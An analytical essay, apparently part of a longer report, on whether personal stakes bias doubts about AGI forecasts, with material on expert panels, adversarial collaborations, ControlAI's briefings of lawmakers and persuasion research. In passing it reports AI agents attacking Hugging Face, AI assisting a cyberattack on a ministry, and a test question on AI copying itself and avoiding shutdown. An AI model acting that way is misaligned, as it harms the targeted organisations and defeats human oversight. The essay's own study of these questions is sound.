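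The most useful sacrifice such an organisation can make is to publish a later date when the evidence supports one, even if its donors then feel less urgency. Publishing an earlier date when progress speeds up may be just as honest, but it doesn't show whether the organisation is acting on belief or interest, because either could lead it to publish that date. Donors could weaken the incentive to publish early dates by promising several years of funding in advance, whatever dates the organisation publishes.

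## Reasons for doubt that do not depend on stakes

Someone with nothing to lose from AGI could still doubt that it will arrive soon. Predictions of human-level AI have failed before, forecasters define it in different ways, technologies rarely transform the world, and firms have been slow to gain much from AI. Anyone who attributes doubt to self-interest needs to show that self-interest explains something these reasons don't.

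### Four ordinary reasons for doubt

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its expert panel, reports that in December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. People who remember these forecasts have good reason to add some years to the next predicted date.

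Recent forecasters, however, have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from 2022 about four mathematics and language benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI achieved, and experts had given them 24.6%. In 2025, 23% of the panel's experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

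Past failures are therefore now a weak reason to doubt that AI will pass the next test, but a better reason to doubt predictions about jobs. Software became good at reading some scans without putting radiologists out of work.

Doubters can also reasonably object that it is unclear what is being forecast. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work. Systems that meet these two standards could arrive years apart. METR avoids the problem by measuring how long a software task takes a skilled human and how often AI completes it. In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos completed tasks that take a skilled human about three hours 80% of the time. Such measurements make progress on software harder to dispute,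 but there is no agreed task length at which a system would count as AGI.

Low base rates are a more general reason for doubt. Agriculture and the industrial revolution are perhaps the only two comparable transformations in 10,000 years, which suggests a 0.2% chance of another in any given decade. Someone who starts from that figure and gives full weight to the three studies that took Anna from 10% to 88% would reach only 11%.

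The base rate is open to dispute, because for most of those 10,000 years nobody was investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in bringing about the next transformation. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay, goes further and argues that estimates of the threat to humanity from technology should start from zero. Taken literally, that would mean no evidence could raise the estimate, because odds of zero multiplied by any number are still zero. Results like those in mathematics should raise a low starting estimate, but how much depends on how closely success on a benchmark is connected to a transformed economy.

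The results of 2026 have weakened the argument from slow adoption less than the other arguments for doubt. Nine in ten executives had recently reported that AI had no effect on productivity. The panel's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Slow adoption is a reason to doubt that a transformation is close, but a poor reason to doubt AGI itself, because AGI could be on sale for years before many firms used it.

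### Comparing groups with different stakes

If stakes strongly influenced forecasts, people who work in the AI industry should expect faster progress than economists do. The institute's panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. *Introducing LEAP* compared these groups on every question about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered many of the questions.

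This counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptical and industry employees enthusiastic. But a comparison of groups this small would usually miss a difference of less than about half a standard deviation, so it doesn't rule out a modest bias. Only 20 of the industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies. The heads of such companies have predicted far faster progress than the panel. They have the most money at stake but also the best access to unreleased systems, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two on their forecasts.

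In spring 2026 the institute also compared experts with superforecasters and the public. The table's last row uses a ten-point scale of technological impact, where electricity is an 8, and covers only people who answered both surveys.

| Median or average forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
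| Year AI does this for eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as forecast in 2025 and then in 2026 | 7.86, then 8.06 | 7.50, then 7.89 | 7.18, then 7.25 |

Superforecasters are respected for a skill that AI may soon match. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best humans were still ahead but would lose their lead in about six months. If people doubted AI because it threatened their expertise, we might expect superforecasters to be especially doubtful. They were especially doubtful in 2025, but they then raised their forecasts of AI progress more than the experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than they previously did, and their median forecast for AGI is 2047, compared with the experts' 2050.

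Superforecasters may be less willing to accept forecasts about their own work. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that "bullish" is the wrong word for what superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute about when AI would beat them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to object, though that doesn't make it wrong.

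The public's date of 2037 looks more like denial. When the survey began, the longest task AI could complete at this success rate took 1.5 hours, so the public's forecast of three hours by December implied a doubling in about eight months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. The other two groups' forecasts also imply a slowdown, but a much smaller one. People with jobs to lose may be reluctant to extrapolate, but the public's late date can be explained without a motive, because people also commonly underestimate compound growth in their own savings, where a larger figure would be good news.

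Another difficulty is that panel members were forecasting when most of them would *agree* that AGI exists. A member who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will deny it until 2045, should answer 2045. The institute missed a similar distinction in 2025, when it reported a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

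### Two attempts to make forecasters agree

If people doubt the forecasts because they haven't heard the arguments properly, a long discussion with well-informed opponents should reduce their doubt. The institute tried this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes, and had incentives to forecast accurately and to share their most persuasive arguments.

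Experts thought AI much more likely to cause human extinction by 2100 than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when they had less risk of embarrassment. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

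This fits the simple model of dread and error, in which bias grows as mistakes do less harm to the person making them. Nobody will check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so a mistake in it would do the forecaster little harm. But the bias would be among people who fear AI, not those who doubt the danger. There may also be no bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive in 2060 would also give low numbers for 2030 and high ones for 2100.

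The estimates may also be unreliable. In a related survey, the public's typical estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question was worded differently, according to a commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Experienced forecasters' estimates probably vary less with wording. On the first 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk, so these results don't show which side to trust.

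In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an eight-week follow-up project to understand why people disagreed about AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

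The discussion contributed little even to that small movement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and they largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' doubt therefore can't have come from refusing to believe that very capable AI was likely this century.

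People can fail to converge without being biased. Suppose two people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, and both give full weight to new evidence that is 64 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. They end at about 6% and 96%, further apart in percentage points than when they began. To agree, they would have to settle on a starting probability, which is a question about base rates that the new evidence doesn't answer.

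They also disagreed about how far to trust long arguments. Sceptics often reason that if an argument for extinction has five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 33% chance of being right. The same arithmetic gives humanity a 33% chance of survival if five safeguards must all hold and each is 80% likely to. The concerned participants put this point first when they summarised their own case, and a commenter on the institute's post noticed that the sceptics had left it out of their summary of that case.

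The institute had recruited both groups because they disagreed strongly, so their stubbornness is weak evidence about people in general. Audiences without a settled view may change their minds much more. At the Harvard talk by Nate Soares, the audience's median estimate of the risk to humanity from AI rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who already knew the subject well changed their views least. They may have been more entrenched or have heard the arguments before.

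### What experts know and what they dispute

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, considers whether experts dismiss the dangers of AI because they don't know the research on them. Of 111 AI experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks.

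The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field recruited about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and their answers may account for much of the correlation. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed didn't reply.

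An experiment within the survey was a better test of cause. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment would probably have detected only a very large effect. It gives little support to the idea that one good article would persuade experts.

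Differences between professions were roughly what self-interest would predict. Industry respondents agreed most strongly that people overstate catastrophic risks, scoring 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But people choose their careers partly because of what they believe. Academics were also slightly more inclined than industry employees to think AGI is too distant to worry about.

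Experts might also disagree because they want different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined this in *Why They Disagree* (2026), using language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI over eight years. The researchers broke each argument into its premises, paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, and identified the claims at the root of each disagreement.

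| Root of the disagreement | Extinction | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
| Present facts | 19% | 8% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate some jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and displaced workers will find new work without government help, and about how much harm to those workers is acceptable.

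The study makes it less likely that these disputes are mainly about values, but it can't rule out motivated reasoning. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why guests argue as they do. According to Kunda's review, people who want a conclusion look for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, so a biased optimist on a podcast would also talk about causes and forecasts. Podcast guests are also often practised advocates and may reason differently from people who have never had to defend an opinion in public.

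### A motive for every view

The forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* shows how easily either side can accuse the other of bias. After the tournament, one commenter wrote that people who work on AI safety have a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger. Another replied that safety research is a poor way to become rich and famous. The first commenter answered that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend entirely on the risk being high.

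A third participant objected that the explanation is too easy to vary. They argued that AI developers have an equally clear incentive to play down the danger, because developers would rather be known for wonderful products than for threatening humanity, and that the same accusation could be made against experts on nuclear war or climate change. The participant accepted that motivated reasoning might explain some of the gap between the groups, but wanted further evidence.

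The objection is sound. Suppose we could find a plausible motive for 95% of people whose beliefs are biased and for 90% of people whose beliefs aren't. If we thought someone was 50% likely to be biased, finding a motive would raise that only to about 51%. A motive is also not direct evidence about whether the belief is true. A superforecaster who dismisses AI risk to protect her reputation for calm judgement may still be right.

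Motives can matter more when they are clearly unequal. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising her estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair reason to examine the concerned side's arguments more carefully. But a superforecaster who had publicly dismissed the danger would also be embarrassed to raise her estimate twentyfold.

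Salvaggio observed that people who work on AGI are self-selected, which complicates both accusations. Another commenter noted that when worried people become safety researchers, they leave the pool of general forecasters, and the remaining forecasters look more sceptical as a group.

### Separating stakes from arguments

Researchers who favour different explanations could agree on a test before they see any data. Bowes and colleagues did this in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), which tested three rival hypotheses about how political ideology affects people's willingness to change their beliefs in response to evidence. They registered their plans for two studies, with 6,181 people in total. A similar study of AI would record each person's job, income and investments instead of their ideology.

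The most useful addition would be to ask people in advance how much a result would change their minds. Suppose Tom, who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10%, says he would move to 18% if an AI company reported a success and to 3% if it didn't. These figures allow for his starting belief and his distrust of the company. If he then moved to only 12% after a success, but to 3% when no success came, neither could explain why he fell short of his prediction only in the first case. One such case might be an accident, but if the pattern appeared only among people with large stakes, it would be good evidence that stakes were biasing them.

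Sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. One of the questions expected to do most to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of disagreeing participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour, though it doesn't by itself settle that question. There appears to be no published follow-up on whether the sceptics have changed their views as much as they said they would.

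Tom could still hide a bias by promising too small a change, so researchers also need to compare forecasts with what happens. The institute's panel is well suited to this because it will keep making forecasts until 2028, and many of its questions will have definite answers by 2030. The institute would need to ask members how they earn their living, what shares they own and how many years they have left to work. If members whose work AI threatened underestimated progress, and equally informed members with secure incomes did not, the threatened members' stakes would be a likely cause.

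## How communicators can take their audience's stakes into account

Researchers haven't yet worked out how far stakes bias beliefs, so someone explaining AI forecasts to an official has to decide what to say first, whom to quote and what to ask for without knowing whether the official's doubts come from self-interest or from good arguments. Campaigners have some experience of this, mostly from meetings with politicians. Psychologists have tested several ways of making unwelcome messages easier to accept, but almost always with messages about health, climate change or party politics.

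### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The most detailed account comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to stop anyone building superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 and only their staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

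ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a short public statement. It noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then claimed that specialised AI brings benefits while superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and called on the UK to introduce the binding regulation it had promised. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported it.

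ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because taking a position felt riskier when nobody else had. Support then grew in proportion to the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters. After that, García Martínez says, it grew faster, as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part.

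Her figures partly support this. In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reported as leticiagarcia (2025) that one in three of the parliamentarians she had met by mid-May 2025 had signed, or about 23 supporters from some 70 briefings. Over the next nine months she gave about 70 more briefings and gained nearly 80 supporters. Unless almost everyone she met was now signing, many people must have joined without a briefing.

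Social proof, the reassurance of seeing others go first, could explain the change. But García Martínez also says that the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made parliamentarians more interested. Growth also did not keep accelerating. The campaign gained eight or nine supporters a month between May 2025 and February 2026, and grew at about the same rate over the following three months.

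García Martínez found that politicians' backgrounds mattered more than their party, though she had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians to feel quite different. Those who had studied computer science, or had worked on other problems that require international cooperation, responded differently from those who hadn't. She warns against changing the message to please one party, because the listener will find out about the inconsistency and stop trusting the speaker. Her rule is to make only arguments that others can repeat.

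She also gives parliamentarians the 2023 expert statement on extinction risk from AI, whose signatories include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she explains what worries them. If she relied on her own word that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it, and she lacks the authority.

One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what to do about it, since a person could go home "very aware" and still not know. García Martínez now brings up possible next steps much earlier. These lessons are all an experienced practitioner's judgements. ControlAI did not give different briefings to similar groups of politicians, so we can't tell which parts of its approach made the difference.

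### What a signature is worth

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. About 48.5% of politicians who hadn't signed before their meeting went on to sign. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings ControlAI had held by then would have produced about 78 supporters. The remaining 47 or so presumably signed by email or before their meeting.

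The assessment isn't independent of ControlAI. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a separate group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, three of which appear in the table. The last column shows each campaign's yearly gain in supporters per staff member who worked on Parliament.

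| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

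ControlAI recruited quickly for its size, on an issue that few politicians had heard of. But the assessment's claim that it recruited more people per staff member than Zero Hour depends on whether Zero Hour had one such employee or two. The campaigns also asked for different things. MPs who backed the Big Ask only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, but that campaign led to the Climate Change Act, while ControlAI's has not yet led to a law.

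Signing the statement is a public act, and we can't infer much about a signatory's beliefs from it. The first sentence is true whether or not AI could cause extinction, because it describes what other people have said. The last sentence is a request that the government keep a promise. A peer who thought extinction very unlikely but wanted AI companies regulated could sign in good conscience. The statement also gives no date, so one supporter may expect superintelligence in 2030 and another in 2090.

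The assessment rates the statement as a demanding request because it was specific and controversial, but for a Labour MP, signing it meant endorsing something her own party had promised. If fear of losing their seats had made MPs reluctant to sign, peers, who never face an election, should have signed more readily. Peers made up 35% of the people briefed by February and about 37% of supporters in May, while MPs made up 42% of those briefed and about 37% of supporters. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and the two counts come from different dates.

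The 48.5% rate also does not apply to politicians in general. ControlAI approached parliamentarians widely, but those who accepted a meeting were probably more curious or more worried than those who ignored the email. García Martínez met 126 parliamentarians, fewer than one in ten members of the five chambers.

Supporters' later actions are better evidence of conviction. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that followed from the briefings, and two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says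 no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill.

That letter demanded much more than the original statement, which 93 MPs and peers had supported by May. But its signatories added their names two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which means many of them might have done so without ever meeting ControlAI. The government declined to support the bill, and such bills rarely become law without its help (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). In November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

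### Concern without action in Washington

An earlier set of meetings in the United States produced much more agreement than action. In May and June 2023, a researcher called Akash, then working with the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers. Akash and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Most staffers had no fixed opinion and were eager to learn, and some were already worried, though Akash had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction.

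Many of the worried staffers had no plans to act. They were glad that someone else was thinking about the problem, but they had many other priorities and didn't expect their member of Congress to work on it. In about one office in ten, the member was interested enough to consider introducing or helping to lead legislation. Akash counted roughly four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help advance a bill.

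Staffers often asked whether he had draft legislation. He didn't, and he later thought he should have brought some, along with a one-page summary. Like García Martínez's parliamentarian, the staffers wanted to know what they could do next. Disbelief doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for them, so a communicator who spent the whole meeting proving that the danger was real would have been arguing for something they already half accepted.

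Politeness makes such meetings hard to judge. Akash noted that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them they have wasted everyone's time, so he gave more weight to people who introduced him to colleagues or sent him drafts of their work. One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* claimed that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

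His four allies are more comparable to the twenty public statements ControlAI gained from about 160 meetings than to its conversion rate for signatures, because allies like these are much rarer than signatures. ControlAI has since expanded to other countries and had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to Andrea (2026). In the United States, it reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. The number of briefings measures effort rather than persuasion, and the British conversion rate may not carry over because American politicians face better-funded opposition than British ones.

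### Threats to identity

A person who feels that a message threatens her worth has a reason to find fault with it. Self-affirmation is meant to weaken that reason by reminding her beforehand of something else she values, usually by having her write for a few minutes about her family, her faith or a friendship. In 2000 the psychologists David Sherman, Leif Nelson and Claude Steele gave women an article linking caffeine to breast disease, much as Kunda had. Coffee drinkers who had first written about an important value accepted the article more readily than those who hadn't.

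In 2015 Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled 144 tests of self-affirmation with health messages. Self-affirmation raised people's acceptance of the message by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The effect on later behaviour was larger, at 0.32. Results for political topics are much weaker. In 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues reported studies by several research teams that consistently found little effect, even though the teams used different affirmation exercises and measured different outcomes, including factual beliefs.

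Nobody appears to have tried self-affirmation with AI forecasts, and asking a senior official to write about something she values, such as her family, before a briefing would be awkward. A communicator could instead acknowledge the parts of the official's work that the forecast doesn't call into question. That may help, but the experimenters didn't test it, and an experienced official will recognise the acknowledgement if it is only flattery.

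### Choosing a messenger and a remedy

Listeners are less likely to take a forecast as an attack when it comes from someone in their own group. They may also trust people who speak against their own interest or their party's usual position. In an experiment published in 2018, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs attributed corrective information about climate science to different partisan sources. The information persuaded Americans most when they attributed it to Republicans.

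Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tried a similar approach outside the laboratory. For a month, they showed Republicans in two competitive congressional districts online videos about climate change presented by conservatives, including a retired general. The share of Republicans who accepted that climate change was happening, caused by people and harmful rose by several percentage points. But they didn't test a version with liberal presenters, so much of the change may have been due to the arguments themselves.

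A good argument can also persuade people whose party leader disagrees with it. In 2023 Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 persuasive messages on 4,531 American partisans and told some of them that their party's leader took the opposite view. Learning the leader's view changed people's opinions, often by more than the message did, but the messages were about as persuasive as they were among participants who weren't told the leader's view.

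ControlAI appeals to the authority of scientists and company heads by showing politicians their names. British officials may pay more attention to someone like Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt cites warnings from the head of MI5 and the government's AI Security Institute. There appears to be no experiment on whether officials find such people more persuasive about AI than a campaigner making the same claims.

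Changing the messenger may not help if listeners dislike the proposed remedy more than the forecast. Offering a different remedy might help, but the best evidence for this is still Campbell and Kay's small, unreplicated experiment on climate policy.

A House of Commons committee recently presented AI regulation in a way that supporters of the industry might accept. In its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, it argued that good safeguards would give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. The committee still wanted a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

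Campaigners disagree about how far to scale back what they ask for. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash says that he gave little emphasis to superintelligence and loss of control, and would now emphasise them more. ControlAI openly asks for a ban. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* thinks it is still unclear whether this achieves more than asking for smaller steps, such as support for the AI Security Institute and better safety tests. The British campaign doesn't show which approach works better, because its first statement asked only for binding regulation, and its call for a ban got most of its attention after the incidents of 2026.

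### Fear, income and a role

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that fear can lead people to deal with a danger, but that if they see nothing they can do, they may manage their fear by denying the danger exists. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this theory by pooling studies with over 27,000 participants. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do something about the threat, and 0.21 when it didn't.

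Frightening messages therefore tended to work even without that assurance, only less well. But this comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok counted only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured behaviour. In those experiments, the threat affected behaviour only when people felt able to act, but very few experiments qualified.

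Most of this research concerns health, where listeners can remove much of the danger themselves by stopping smoking or getting vaccinated. A clerk can't prevent AGI by retraining, so climate change is a closer comparison, and results there are modest. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported a test of 11 techniques on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The most successful technique for strengthening belief, making climate change feel closer, did so by only 2.3%. Material that aroused negative emotions made people 12.1% more willing to share information, but no technique persuaded them to put more effort into a task that funded tree planting. The benefits were mostly limited to people who weren't already sceptical.

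Nobody seems to have tested AI forecasts that combine fear with a practical response. Menon and Zhang's experiment varied only the date.

A communicator could also try to reduce what the listener stands to lose. In the simple model of dread and error, protecting someone's income makes *L* smaller, so she has less reason to disbelieve the forecast. The closest real case is Spain's 2018 decision to close its coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and investment in the mining areas. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found that the governing Socialists then gained about two percentage points in mining municipalities compared with similar places elsewhere. This is evidence that compensation can make a policy more popular, but we can't tell from election results whether any miner became more willing to believe in climate change. The income guarantee for radiologists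 would test this directly for AI, but only a government or a large employer could credibly promise it.

People who would lose standing may care more about having a role in what comes next. In an experiment that Lester Coch and John French published in 1948, managers at an American pyjama factory simply told one group of only 18 workers about new working methods. Three of them left within 40 days, while nobody left from the groups that had helped plan the changes. When French and two colleagues tried the idea in a Norwegian factory, participation did not raise output. Both experiments tested cooperation with a change that managers had already decided to make, whereas a forecast of AGI gives people much less to take part in.

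### A briefing for a permanent secretary

Suppose Ruth finally decides to speak up at work and has to brief Margaret, her ministry's permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant in a British department). Margaret thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be able to do most office work within five years. She has spent thirty years learning how people move between jobs, and ministers rely on her for that knowledge. She is also about to sign a ten-year contract for software to help the ministry's caseworkers, at £40 million a year.

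Ruth's first draft is an argument about dates. Margaret replies that forecasters have been wrong before and that an expert panel's median forecast is 2050. Ruth explains why she thinks the panel is too slow. After half an hour they have agreed on nothing, and Margaret has spent the time thinking of reasons AGI is far away.

Ruth then rewrites the briefing around the decision Margaret has to make.

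| Part of the briefing | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 | The software contract, and what would make it a bad purchase |
| AI Security Institute's warning, with its stated uncertainty | On the last page | Straight after the opening |
| Forecasts | The project's figure, the panel's 2050 and Ruth's own 70% chance of AGI by 2035, with arguments for the earlier dates | The same three figures side by side, with what each one assumes |
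| Effect on the ministry | AI may be able to do much of its work, including advice to ministers | The same sentence, followed by what the ministry would have to do if many people lost their jobs at once |
| Request | Take early dates seriously | Add a break clause to the contract and put someone in charge of a contingency plan |

The revised draft keeps every claim and number from the first but changes the order and the request. Margaret can now do something useful without first conceding the argument about dates.

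Suppose the supplier would charge £8 million for a clause that lets the ministry leave after five years. If AI has made the software obsolete by then, leaving would save the remaining £200 million. The clause is worth buying if the chance of obsolescence is above 4%. Margaret puts it at 10%, which means the clause would save £20 million on average, so she can remain a sceptic and still agree to it. If Margaret expects to retire before the five years are up, Ruth could suggest recording both their estimates in the file, where Margaret's successor will see them. Kunda's review found that people who expect to justify a judgement tend to make it more carefully.

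The AI Security Institute is a better first source for Margaret than the AI Futures Project, because it is part of the government she works for and doesn't ask her to accept a predicted date. In a letter that Burnham made public on 30 November, the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but called itself "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Ruth has to include those two words when she cites the letter, and they also make it more credible to someone who distrusts confident predictions.

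Margaret's standing depends on ministers needing her, so Ruth points out that they may soon need her a lot. Burnham has set up and will chair a Cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If its members ask how AI would affect employment, few people in government could tell them more than Margaret. This is a true reason for her to take an interest, but claiming that her expertise will always be scarce would be untrue, or at least unsupported.

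Ruth could mislead Margaret a little in other ways. She could lower her 70% to 40% to sound more moderate. She could bring up the cyberattack that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline in November. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted in it. The attack would get Margaret's attention, and it matters for the ministry's security, but it is very weak evidence for AGI by 2035. Ruth could also mention that Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, signed the September letter to Burnham, but she would need to add that the letter called for a ban on superintelligence, even though Margaret may then think less of the warning.

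The second briefing might work better, but that is a guess based on evidence from other subjects. Researchers could test it by randomly giving several hundred civil servants one briefing or the other, then asking separately for their forecasts and their decision on the contract. The second briefing might well change the decisions but not the forecasts.

### Where adapting a message goes wrong

Telling people that their stakes are biasing them is a bad way to use the research on stakes, because people readily accept that others are biased but rarely accept it of themselves. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked students to rate themselves against their peers, then told them that people tend to rate themselves too highly. About three-quarters of those who had rated themselves above average still said their ratings were accurate or too modest. An official who is told that her career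 is clouding her judgement also has good reason to take offence, since the speaker usually has no evidence for this other than her having a career.

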